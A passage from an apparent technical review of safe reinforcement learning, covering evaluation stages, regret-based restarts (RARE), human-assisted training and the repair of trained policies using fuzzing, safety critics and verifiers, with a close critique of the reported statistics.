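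The other way is to change the replay priorities instead of where episodes start. Each stored experience gets the priority $(1 - E(J_i) + \epsilon_p)^\alpha$, where $J_i$ is the region in which its episode began and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the effect. Müller (2022) points out in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* that this variant uses no importance weights. That seems justified, because given the state and action, where the episode began does not affect what happens next.

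In both variants, $E$ can measure something other than the reward. In Racetrack the natural goal is to maximize the probability of reaching the finish, but a reward of 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else gives an agent early in training almost nothing to learn from. A very large penalty for crashing teaches the agent to drive in circles. The researchers therefore trained the agent with a compromise reward of +100 for finishing and −50 for crashing, and used the probability of finishing to decide where to train.

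### What the Racetrack experiments found

At each step the agent can change the car's speed by at most one unit in each direction. The ground is slippery, so commands fail 10 per cent of the time on the Maze map and 50 per cent of the time on the River and Barto-big maps. The main baseline was deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network learns to predict the return of each action. Another baseline was a version of DQN that replays the experiences it predicted worst.

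Evaluation stages reduced the variance in return between starting cells by up to about 40 per cent and slightly raised the average return. The largest gains came in dead ends, where the car first has to drive away from the finish. On Barto-big, a simpler map, the probability of finishing did not improve. For individual agents on Maze, Müller reports that the one trained with shifted starts finished from 72 per cent of its starts on average, compared with 62 per cent for DQN. The average return was 47 with evaluation-based replay, compared with 0 for DQN with error-based replay, which had concentrated its training on one corner of the map.

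That last comparison shows that a large prediction error is a poor substitute for a measured failure. The other results depended on the training algorithm. With a variant called dueling DQN, performance improved in the difficult cells, but the average over all of Maze hardly changed. An actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy network directly, still could not finish from most of the map, although shifted starts enlarged the area from which it could. In a gridworld with six moving obstacles, dueling DQN with shifted starts did better in the difficult cells and slightly worse over the whole grid, the same trade-off described earlier.

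These results may be overstated for two reasons. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs, not the average. It also gives every method the same number of training episodes without counting the runs used for evaluation. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes up to 738 runs. A map with 100 starting cells could therefore need 73,800 evaluation runs per stage, compared with only 10,000 training episodes between stages. Where simulation takes a lot of compute, it would be fairer to give the baseline an equivalent amount of extra training.

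The evaluation tests only a car standing still in each cell, but a car that enters the same cell at high speed may be in much more danger.

### Why regret is a better guide than failure

Evaluation stages work only if the ordinary starts cover most of the environment. Müller showed this on a River map by letting the car start only on the starting line. The trained agent finished 80 per cent of the time. It drove well on the left of the map, where most of its training had taken place, and badly elsewhere. None of the permitted starts could put it directly in the places where it needed practice.

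*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) solves this by saving states that the agent visits and restarting episodes from them. Its method, RARE, which dates from 2024, saves a state if the network's value prediction there disagrees with the prediction one step later, or if the state is unfamiliar. Before each evaluation stage, it discards some of the saved states so that the rest are widely spread, then evaluates the policy from these and from the ordinary start states.

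RARE also ranks states by regret instead of success rate. Evaluation stages use only the success rate, so they can devote more and more episodes to unavoidable failures. Regret is the difference between the best possible performance from a state and the current policy's performance. If performance means the probability of staying safe, the regret is $p^*(s) - p_\pi(s)$, which is zero wherever the policy is already optimal.

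Suppose the policy succeeds 35 per cent of the time in a narrow alley, where the best possible policy would succeed 40 per cent of the time. At a corner it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the best possible policy would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Ranking by failure rate, with the minimum of 0.2 added, gives priorities of 0.85 for the alley and 0.60 for the corner, so the alley gets 59 per cent of the extra effort. Ranking by regret, the gap between the best possible success rate and the actual one, gives 0.25 and 0.55 with the same minimum added, and the alley's share falls to 31 per cent.

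Nobody knows the best possible performance, so RARE approximates it:

$$\hat{R}(s) = E_{best}(s) - E_\pi(s)$$

Here $E_{best}(s)$ is the best result that any earlier evaluation stage recorded close to $s$. If there is none, the algorithm sets it to 1, which guarantees a new state some attention. The chance of starting from a state is then proportional to $\hat{R}(s) + \epsilon_p$, multiplied by $1-\psi$ for ordinary starts and by $\psi$ for saved states. The factor $\psi$ is the agent's average performance from the ordinary starts, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. While the agent is still weak at the original task, most of the weight stays on the ordinary starts. (The denominator in the published formula does not make the probabilities add up to 1, so anyone implementing it should normalize them.)

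The approximation can be too low or too high. If no policy during training has ever succeeded near a state, $E_{best}$ will be low after the first evaluation, and a difficult but solvable state will look unsolvable. Only the minimum priority then keeps the agent practising there. But a good result from a nearby state may come from a much easier situation, such as the same cell at a lower speed, and the algorithm will then train for an improvement that is impossible.

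On one Racetrack map with two starting cells, RARE reached the finish with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for DQN and 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that returns to rarely visited states. RARE also beat these baselines on Maze and on a larger map, but not on River. In a gridworld with a door, moving obstacles and about 30 billion states, DQN never found the goal, Go-Explore did, and RARE outperformed both. These averages exclude training runs that never reached the goal, so they don't measure how reliably each method produces a successful agent.

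To test regret separately, Gros and colleagues built a map with a narrow passage where even a perfect driver often crashes. Without regret, the algorithm kept returning to the cells beyond the passage long after the agent had stopped being able to improve there. With regret, it trained there less, and the version that changes the starting positions finished more often overall. Because they designed the map to show this effect, the result shows that regret can help, but not how often ordinary tasks have such places.

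### Beyond grids

*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested RARE on simulated robots with continuous movement. It combined RARE with two widely used training algorithms, PPO and SAC, in the Safety Gymnasium environments. In one task, a robot earns rewards for driving around a circle, and in the other, for reaching goals among hazards. Scherer trained five agents per setting in the circle task but only one in the goal task, so the goal task results are only suggestive.

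The results are mixed. With a car-like robot in the circle task, both versions of RARE raised SAC's average survival probability, which is the chance of finishing an episode without a crash. With PPO at medium difficulty, RARE slightly lowered the average but reduced the standard deviation between agents from 0.22 to 0.06, which is useful to an engineer who can train only one agent. With a simpler robot at the highest difficulty, ordinary SAC survived almost every episode and both RARE versions did considerably worse. Retraining on weak spots can do little to improve an agent that has almost none, and it may make the agent worse.

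Safety scores can be misleading when considered without reward. In the goal task, when the only reward was 5 points per goal, ordinary PPO survived with a probability of 0.85 and RARE with only 0.36. But ordinary PPO earned an average of 1.30 points per episode, compared with 5.58 for RARE, so it probably survived mostly because it hardly went anywhere.

The archive may be part of the problem because it sorted states only by the robot's position. The goal task places hazards at random, so the same position can be safe in one episode and unsafe in the next. An estimate of the best possible performance at that position therefore means little.

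### When nobody can reset the world

Restarting from a chosen state is easy only in a simulator that can save and restore its full state, and Scherer had to modify Safety Gymnasium to allow this. Otherwise, the agent has to reach the chosen state by itself. Gros and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to take it there. This would take extra steps, and on a real robot it would mean deliberately approaching danger. Another method, Leave No Trace, trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting position and lets the robot explore only while a safe return seems likely. This reduces manual resets, but the robot may never enter the states where it most needs practice.

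Changing only the replay priorities, as in the original evaluation stages, avoids restarts during training, but replay creates no new experience. In the example at the start of this section, an algorithm could replay the 100 ordinary visits 100 times each and make as many updates as it would from 10,000 visits. It would still have only 100 sets of random outcomes to learn from, and it could learn nothing about actions the agent never tried.

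### Asking a person in risky states

If an agent still fails after many attempts because it never finds the right action, a person can demonstrate it. Watching every episode would be tedious when only one in 1,000 becomes dangerous, so the system can use a safety critic to predict risk and hand control to the person when the risk exceeds a threshold. The person keeps control until the risk has fallen, and the agent learns to imitate the recorded actions. The system can also hand over control in unfamiliar states, where the critic's predictions are less reliable.

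When dangerous episodes are rare, even a good critic will ask for help mostly when nothing is wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 episodes are dangerous, and the critic recognizes 90 per cent of them but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. It will make 90 justified requests and 999 unnecessary ones. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but delays the true ones, and failure may already be unavoidable when the person takes over. The recordings also begin when the danger does, so they teach the agent to recover from danger but not to avoid it. Adding states from the few seconds before each request to the set of training starts would help the agent learn to avoid danger.

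Human guidance has some experimental support. Scherer describes a 2023 study in which Ou and Tavakoli used it to train simulated surgical robots to follow moving objects and pick up gauze. The robots learned faster, more safely and from less data than with the baseline methods. This supports human help in general, but not the rule of asking for it only when the risk is high. To test that rule directly, researchers could give two agents the same number of minutes of human help, one in risky states and the other at random moments, and compare how often each fails afterwards.

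## Repairing a trained policy from its failures

Engineers often find an unsafe region only after training has finished, when the policy already does most of its task well. They can then repair the policy by changing it to remove the known failures while keeping its other behaviour the same. This is difficult in a neural network because the same weights determine its actions in many states. A typical example comes from *AeroRSI* (2026), a method for drones that navigate from camera images and written instructions. Its repairs contain many turns, so a policy trained only on them tends to turn too often in the rest of the flight. The method therefore also trains the policy to repeat its current actions in states that need no repair.

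A repair method also needs a source of better behaviour, since a failed episode shows only what went wrong. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety controller that takes over when it predicts danger, and trains the policy on data from the controller so that the controller has to step in less often. Other methods search for successful runs, learn a safety critic or use a solver to choose new actions.

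### Learning from safe runs near the failure

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) find better actions without human help. They start from the one successful run found in the search for boundary states. A genetic algorithm then inserts, replaces and removes actions, and joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. It favours runs that earn a high return or reach new states. For each Super Mario level, the algorithm simulated 5,000 episodes, and every run that finished the level became a demonstration.

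The repair itself works as follows:

1. Test the policy from the boundary states and list those where it fails, the "repair states".
2. Go through every step of every demonstration and keep the steps within a distance Δ of a repair state. In Super Mario, this is the horizontal distance, and Δ is about as far as Mario travels during one test.
3. Store these steps permanently in one replay buffer. Run the unrepaired policy to fill a second buffer with 20,000 steps of its own experience.
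4. Update the network on batches of 32 steps drawn from both buffers. Raise the share of demonstrations gradually from zero to a half.
5. Let the agent play 5,000 more episodes while it learns from equal shares of demonstrations and its own experience.
6. Test the new policy. If it still fails, repeat the repair with the old and new repair states together.

At update $i$ of $N$ in step 4, demonstrations make up a share $0.5\,i/N$ of the batch, so halfway through, a batch contains 8 demonstration steps and 24 of the policy's own. This gradual increase and the second buffer keep the training data from shifting abruptly away from what the network was trained on.

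The network also has to learn to prefer the demonstrated actions. For this, the training adds a penalty to the usual prediction errors, whose standard form is

$$J_E = \max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a) + m(a_E,a)\,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $Q$ is the network's estimate of future reward, $a_E$ is the demonstrated action, and $m$ is zero for that action and a fixed positive margin for every other. The penalty is zero only when the estimate for the demonstrated action is higher than every other action's by at least the margin. For repair, Tappler and colleagues initially gave the penalty a tenth of its usual weight to change the policy carefully. *AeroRSI* adds no penalty on the original action, because that action may still be correct in many other states.

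A successful run can contain bad decisions that worked by luck, so in a random environment an engineer should replay each demonstration several times before training on it.

### Repair compared with longer training

Tappler and colleagues tested whether repair does more than extra training. They trained a Super Mario agent for 15,000 episodes, then compared two ways of using another 15,000. Extended training used them all for ordinary play. In the repair option, 5,000 went to fuzzing and 5,000 to each of two rounds of repair. They ran each option five times, always starting from the same base agent.

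In Level 3, which has many pits, extended training improved neither reward nor safety. One round of repair brought test failures close to zero, but the reward stayed low because the agents kept failing at a point the tests did not cover. For a second round, Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations near that point, restored the full weight of the penalty and lengthened step 4. After this second round, the agents earned more reward than agents trained with demonstrations from the start, and test failures remained rare.

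In Level 4, the base agent already earned a good reward. Extended training made it less safe, even though dying lowers its reward. The first round of repair also reduced safety, because it made other tests fail while fixing most of the failing ones. The second round fixed most of the remaining problems, leaving only one test that still failed in three of the five runs.

They also repaired an agent in a gridworld with three rooms, doors and lava. The tests replaced 1 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones, so an agent that walked right beside the lava would sometimes fall in. After repair, 0.62 per cent of tests failed. The text gives the failure rate before repair as 16 per cent, but the chart stops at 3 per cent, so the correct figure is probably 1.6 per cent. If so, repair removed about 60 per cent of the failures. Extended training did not reduce failures.

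The repaired policies were scored on the same tests used to select the repair states, so the scores probably overstate the improvement in safety. In Level 3, for example, the agents passed nearly every test after the first round but still could not get past one point in the level.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the repaired agents learned from demonstrations and the agents with extended training had none. In a separate experiment on Level 3, demonstrations from the whole level helped new agents learn, while agents without them made hardly any progress. Demonstrations might therefore explain much of the gain, whether or not they come from near the failures. A better control would give the agents with extended training the same number of demonstrations from random places.

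### Repair as constrained optimization

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, need no demonstrations. They treat repair as an optimization problem: find the network weights θ that give the highest return, subject to the condition that the policy no longer fails from any known counterexample. For a set of counterexamples $S^c$, the problem is

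$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau(s_0,\pi_\theta))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau(s_0,\pi_\theta) \text{ is safe for all } s_0 \in S^c$$

where $\tau(s_0,\pi_\theta)$ is the trajectory from $s_0$ under the policy and $G$ is its return. The expectation covers all the permitted starting states, while the constraint covers only the counterexamples. They assume a deterministic environment, so each start leads to exactly one trajectory.

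The constraint is the difficult part. Checking it requires simulating a whole episode from every counterexample each time the weights change. Improving the weights by gradient descent also requires calculating how a small change in them would alter each trajectory. A change in one action changes the next state, which changes the next action, and so on. If each step magnifies a small deviation by a factor of 1.2, the deviation is about 80 million times as large after 100 steps. Gradients that grow this way, called exploding gradients, make training unstable.

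Boetius and Leue avoid this calculation with a safety critic. They first define a function $c(s)$ that is zero or positive exactly when state $s$ is safe. For the car and the kerb, it could be the distance to the kerb, with a minus sign once the car has crossed it. The safety value of a starting state is the lowest value of this function along the trajectory:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \min_t c(s_t)$$

If the distances in an episode are 4, 2, 1 and −0.5 metres, the safety value is −0.5. The critic, $\tilde V_\pi$, learns to predict this number. The constraint becomes $\tilde V_\pi(s_0) \geq 0$ for every counterexample, so a single prediction replaces the simulated episode and its long chain of derivatives.

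The paper defines the critic as a function of the state alone, so the critic can't provide a gradient for the policy's weights. It would also need to take the policy's action as an input, as critics in many reinforcement learning algorithms do. Even then, a constraint at the starting state would correct only the first action. If the mistake comes later, an implementation would probably have to apply the constraint along the whole failing trajectory.

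The critic can also be wrong. If it rates a counterexample as safe, the constraint already appears to hold, and nothing pushes the policy to change there. Boetius and Leue therefore repair the critic and the policy together:

1. Train the critic, with the added condition that it must give a negative value to every known start from which the current policy fails.
2. Update the policy until the critic gives every counterexample a value of at least zero.
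3. Run the policy from the counterexamples, and return to step 1 if any of them still leads to failure.

Once the policy passes all of these, an outer loop searches for new counterexamples, adds them to the old ones and starts again.

### When the repair loop can guarantee safety

The outer loop stops when the policy no longer fails from any counterexample in the collection. Whether this proves the policy safe depends on how new counterexamples are found. A fuzzer reports real failures but can miss others, so it may find none only because it did not search for long enough. A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if the loop stops with one, the policy is safe from every permitted start, as far as the model of the environment is correct.

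But the loop is not guaranteed to stop, because each repair can create new failures. The inner loop can also cycle between failures. Suppose a car steers left from some starting state and hits a wall. The critic learns to recognize this crash, and the policy changes to steering right, where it hits another wall. Because the policy no longer steers left, the critic can forget the crash on the left while it learns to recognize the one on the right. The next update can then make the policy steer left again.

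The remedy is to keep earlier unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data, just as the outer loop keeps old counterexamples. This prevents the policy from returning to known failures, but new ones could still keep appearing indefinitely.

Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so we don't know how good a critic their method would need. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025) tested a related method in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*. They pair the policy with a certificate, a learned function meant to prove that the policy has the desired property, and retrain both on violations that a monitor detects while the system runs. This raised the safety rate in two control tasks.

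### Practising in small models of the failure

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use counterexamples earlier, while the agent is still exploring an unknown environment. They want fewer failures during training and do not repair a finished policy, but their method also turns known failures into practice material:

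1. The agent explores while a statistical test tracks how often it violates the safety property. When the evidence that the violation rate exceeds a limit λ is strong enough, exploration pauses.
2. A program draws boxes around the unsafe states visited so far and uses them to divide the state space into a small number of abstract states. It estimates the transition probabilities between these from the recorded episodes. In one grid, 3,200 states became 30.
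3. A solver extracts the smallest part of this model in which the probability of harm exceeds λ. By ruling out earlier answers, it can find several such parts, on average between 6 and 21 per pause, depending on the environment.
4. The agent trains inside these small models. For each move, the program picks a matching real transition from the records. If the move ends in an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty, which lowers its estimates for the actions that led there.
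5. The agent resumes exploring, and the statistical test starts afresh.

The method does not forbid any action. It makes actions that have led to harm less attractive, so the agent chooses them less often.

Ji and Filieri compared this with ordinary Q-learning, or with its neural-network version where positions were continuous. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Environment | Safe episodes, ordinary training | Safe episodes, with counterexamples | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, with counterexamples |
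|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 29.9% | 57.2% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Frozen Lake, a slippery grid | 33.9% | 44.3% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Grid with continuous positions | 54.8% | 68.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

They report an average safety gain of 40.3 per cent, which is the mean of the four relative gains. The first grid, where the share of safe episodes almost doubled, raises this mean considerably, and without it the mean is about 23 per cent. In the two environments where an earlier safe-learning method also worked, the gain over that method averaged 29.1 per cent.

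The safety requirement allowed violations in up to 35 per cent of episodes in Frozen Lake and 20 per cent elsewhere. None of the average violation rates met this requirement, but they include the early episodes, before the agent had learned about the dangers. In the first grid, the agent needed no more training in the small models after about 1,000 episodes.

These models contain only behaviour that ends in harm, so an action that is usually safe can look worse than it is. The same thing can happen when an algorithm replays crashes more often than safe outcomes. Further exploration can correct the error, and Ji and Filieri argue that the process converges to a policy with the highest reward possible under the safety requirement, if any policy meets it. If an engineer used the small models to repair a finished policy, the error would go uncorrected unless the agent resumed exploring. Practising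 on these models also teaches the agent which actions to avoid but, unlike a demonstration, does not show it a good alternative.

### Repairs that a verifier checks

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) combined repair with verification and included the kind of control missing from the Super Mario experiments. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple comparisons such as "is the speed below 0.5?". This makes it practical for a verifier to follow whole sets of states through many steps and find the first step at which any of them might become unsafe.

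Starting episodes in the violating states would be too late for the policy to learn to avoid them, so the method traces those states back, by ten steps in Cart Pole. Half of the new training episodes begin in the regions it finds, and the rest begin normally. After each round, the new tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. The control used the same procedure, but all its episodes began normally.

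In Cart Pole, the original trees were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average. Repair raised this average to at least 92.7 steps, and the control raised it to at least 85.2. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from further training and keeping only trees that passed the check. Starting from counterexamples mainly saved time, since two rounds of repair matched ten rounds of the control. The true difference in provably safe steps between repair and the control may be larger, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 repair runs and 26 of the 48 control runs. The verifier did not prove any tree safe for the full 200 steps.

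The average return fell from 496 to 423 with repair and to 477 with the control. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because training episodes ended by step 200, while the return covered 500 steps. The control had the same limit, so the larger drop with repair probably came from the different starting states.

The method worked better in Mountain Car, where the car had to reach the hilltop within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a tree that provably did this from every permitted start, compared with 46 for the control. The return rose equally with the method and the control.

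A repaired policy cannot be proved safe merely by learning the test cases, because the proof covers every permitted start in the model. The proof also covers failures that tests would almost never find. For example, one Cart Pole policy with a nearly perfect average return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts.

Fine-tuning gives engineers little control over which other decisions change. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, edit individual decisions instead. Their controllers divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. When verification fails, their method, ReachECO, works backwards from the violation until it finds a step where another action still leads to safety. A solver then looks for actions that satisfy all the requirements found so far while staying close to the original controller.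 The patch changes actions only in the affected cells.

Unlike the repair loop with a safety critic, this procedure always ends, because there are finitely many cells and actions and each new requirement rules out the controller that just failed. It may end without an answer, but any controller it certifies is safe in the model.

ReachECO repaired and certified all five controllers in a cruise-control task, where a car must not hit the one in front. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because collisions had been lowering it. The repairs changed 8 to 13 per cent of the controllers' decisions, while fine-tuning methods changed 41 to 97 per cent. One of these methods, STLGym, was given only a definition of a collision, and none of the controllers it produced was completely safe even in tests.

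A map of the states where failure is unavoidable makes this kind of repair much faster. On a smaller version of the task, verification and repair took 163 seconds without a map, 29 seconds when the program built one as it went along, and 3 seconds when it had the exact map from the start. In another task, steering a car around two obstacles, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs but did not pass verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells, and the new controller passed. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, because the verifier overestimates the set of states the car can reach. All the tasks had only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the main challenge.

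*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, repairs policies that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The method finds the decision that made failure possible, then changes the trees' output values as little as possible to force a different choice there. The new choice may also be unsafe, but later rounds can find and exclude it, because the method keeps a record of all the faults it has found. In 13 planning domains, with few exceptions, the share of unsafe starting states fell substantially and the policies reached their goals at least as often as before. The repairs also corrected similar faults that the search had not found. A simpler method, which penalized a bad action only in the exact state where it occurred, did much worse.

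An ordinary neural network has no separate cells or output values to edit, so Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, make small random changes to the weights. A barrier in the objective protects starting regions that a verifier has already approved. In two benchmarks, all of those regions stayed approved. The method repaired 81.4 per cent of the failing regions in one but only 23.5 per cent in the other, so engineers who insist on keeping every approved region may have to leave many failures in place.

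## Whether repairs hold outside the cases repaired

A repaired policy can do well on the tests that supplied its repair cases, as in Super Mario, without becoming safer anywhere else. Engineers therefore also need a held-out test, made up of cases not used to find the failures or retrain the policy. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which Kang, You and colleagues released in July 2026, combines a held-out test with a second check. They made six repaired versions of one policy, each using crashes from a different testing method, and then ran all six methods on every version.

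### Six ways of finding crashes

The six methods are random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and three fuzzers designed to find varied crashes. SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if the test's sequence of states resembles earlier ones. QDFuzz looks for failures in which the agent behaves in different ways. G-Model trains a generative network on normal conditions and uses it to produce abnormal ones.

Kang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 12 hours each, in three environments. The policies were already fairly reliable, failing in 1.1 per cent of random tests in Mountain Car, 1.6 per cent in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and 7.2 per cent in the driving simulator CARLA. A failure counted only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same start. "Crash" is used loosely here and includes a car failing to climb the hill in time.

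The table shows the average number of crashes per run. The last two columns show how many groups the BipedalWalker crashes formed when sorted by starting conditions and by the robot's movements.

| Tester | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Groups of starts | Groups of movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
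| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 2.0 | 16.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, although its CARLA total varied so much between runs that its lead there is uncertain. Random testing came second in the two simpler environments, mainly because it is fast. In BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, compared with 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz.

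Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz took far longer than random testing to find a first failure in Cart Pole. Kang and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, but they used a newer version of MDPFuzz and counted every crash found in 12 hours. They treated two crashes as different if either the start or the trajectory differed, so a fuzzer that finds one weak spot can reach a high count by mutating the same crash. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes formed only two groups by behaviour, while random testing's 157 formed about six.

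CureFuzz had 1,000 starting conditions to work from in BipedalWalker, and it found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of its five runs. It probably drops each starting condition after a single crash. If so, its total measures how many starting conditions it can turn into a crash, but not how easily it does so.

### Six repairs of one walker

Kang and colleagues tested repair only in BipedalWalker. They left out Mountain Car because they considered it so simple that a policy might overfit, and CARLA because training would have taken more than a month.

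For each repair, they filled a replay buffer with 10,000 transitions, or single steps, from one tester's crashes and 90,000 from the policy's original training data. Each crash transition had a weight of 10 and each ordinary one a weight of 1, so the share of crash transitions among the samples was

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10}{10{,}000 \times 10 + 90{,}000 \times 1} = \frac{10}{19} \approx 53\%$$

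The policy then went through 50,000 small updates on this buffer without taking any new steps in the simulator.

This method is simple, but it has two weaknesses. From a crash, the policy can learn what to avoid but not which action would be better. Choosing transitions by their outcome can also make an action look more dangerous than it is, as in the earlier example of replayed crashes. The robot senses only the ground just ahead, so the same observation and action can lead to a fall on one course and not on another.

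In the next table, percentages show the change in the number of crashes found after the repair, so a minus sign is an improvement. In the held-out test, the original policy failed 16 times from 1,000 random starts.

| Source of the crashes | Same tester | Random testing | Range over the other five testers | Held-out failures | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −51.2% to +15.3% | 26 | 20 |
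| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −59.3% to +23.5% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | −57.7% to +47.8% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | −2.4% to +27.6% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −79.5% to −2.0% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | −19.5% to +30.7% | 19 | 15 |

When Kang and colleagues used QDFuzz's crashes for the repair, QDFuzz found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes afterwards, but random testing found 15.1 per cent more and MDPFuzz found 30.7 per cent more. QDFuzz's count fell further, by 51 to 80 per cent, when the repair used crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz. The 41.5 per cent fall therefore has little to do with the choice of QDFuzz's crashes, because QDFuzz's count drops after almost any repair. If Kang and colleagues had checked each repair only with the tester that supplied its crashes, no repair would have looked harmful, and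 QDFuzz would have seemed by far the best source of crashes.

CureFuzz can miss that a repair has made the policy much worse. It found 804 crashes both before and after the repair with its own data, although random testing found 47.8 per cent more after that repair than before. CureFuzz's count stayed between 785 and 804 after all six repairs, as one would expect if it allows only one crash per starting condition.

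Only the repair that used SeqDivFuzz's crashes improved the policy against every tester, by between 2.0 and 79.5 per cent. The paper's text gives the lower figure as 17.5 per cent, but its table shows smaller gains against four of the testers. In 12 of the 30 cases where a repaired policy was tested by a different tester from the one that supplied the crashes, the number of crashes rose. SeqDivFuzz was the tester in five of these 12, and its count rose from 85 to between 98 and 105, possibly by chance. In the other seven, the policy had been repaired with crashes from CureFuzz, G-Model or QDFuzz.

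The paper gives no measure of how much the results would vary if the repair were repeated from the same crashes. It also doesn't explain why the crash counts before repair are lower than in the first experiment. For example, QDFuzz started from 2,418 crashes instead of 7,330.

### What a few failures in a thousand mean

Before the repair with QDFuzz's crashes, the policy failed 16 of the held-out cases. The repair fixed 12 of these but introduced 15 regression faults, meaning failures on cases that the policy had handled before, so the total rose to 19. Each of the other repairs fixed 10 to 14 of the original failures and created 9 to 20 new ones.

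If a repair made no difference overall, each case that changed would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure. Among 27 changed cases, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 15 would then occur about 70 per cent of the time. The most uneven result was 10 fixed and 20 broken, after the repair that used crashes from random testing, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 10 per cent of the time. None of the six results is good evidence that the failure rate changed.

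The held-out test was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent. Given how many cases changed outcome, Kang and colleagues would have needed about 23,500 cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Their random tester could run that many in about 40 minutes of simulation per policy.

Their 12-hour random tests provide much of the missing evidence, since they draw starts in the same way as the held-out test and found thousands of crashes. In these tests, repairs with crashes from SeqDivFuzz, MDPFuzz and random testing made ordinary failures 8 to 18 per cent rarer, while repairs with crashes from the other three methods made them 15 to 48 per cent more common. The deterioration after the repair with QDFuzz's crashes may therefore be real, but the evidence for it is the random tester's count, not the three extra held-out failures. The small held-out test wrongly suggested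 that the repair with G-Model's crashes had helped, as failures fell from 16 to 13 while random testing found 27.6 per cent more crashes.

### Why the gains stay local

One cause is that the policy overfits to the tester. Each tester samples crashes in its own way, and a policy can learn to handle that sample without learning to walk more safely. Kang and colleagues suspect that the crashes CureFuzz finds are so abnormal that training on them makes the policy less suited to ordinary conditions. This would explain why the retrained policy fell more often in random tests.

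Forgetting is another cause, because the same weights control the robot on every kind of ground. The 90,000 ordinary transitions should have protected against forgetting, but every repair still produced regression faults.

A repair can also replace one failure with another. In BipedalWalker, the robot can fall forward at low speed or backward after losing its posture, and a policy that learns to lean back to avoid the first kind of fall may become more prone to the second. This is only a possible example, because Kang and colleagues do not report which kinds of fall replaced which. However, the number of fixed and broken cases shows that failures did occur from new starting states after the repair, as they did in Level 4 of Super Mario.

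Some of these changes in outcome may have nothing to do with the crash data. Many walks may be so close to a fall that any change to the weights would make some of them fall and keep others upright. Fine-tuning the policy on 100,000 ordinary transitions with no crashes, then counting how many held-out cases change, would measure this effect. The study has no such control, so it is unclear how many of the regression faults come from the crash data and how many any retraining would cause.

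### What might make repairs last

Kang and colleagues recommend using diverse crashes, and the success of SeqDivFuzz's data seems to support this. But the kind of diversity matters. SeqDivFuzz's crashes started in varied conditions, though they formed only two groups of movements. QDFuzz's crashes formed the most groups, and they made the policy worse against three other testers. With only one result of each kind, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

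SeqDivFuzz's data may instead have worked well because it included long stretches of the run-up to each fall, where the robot could still recover. To supply 10,000 transitions from 85 crashes, SeqDivFuzz must have contributed an average of about 118 steps per crash. MDPFuzz had 8,952 crashes, so if the sampling was even, its share of the buffer contained about one step from each. Repeating the experiment with the same number of crashes and steps from each tester would separate the two explanations.

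Successful examples may also help. *FAR* (2026), a method that lets robots learn from failed attempts and retry, pairs failed actions with successful ones because learning from failures alone can be unstable and distort what the policy has already learned. Kang and colleagues' buffer contained plenty of ordinary walking but didn't pair the crashes with successful actions from similar situations.

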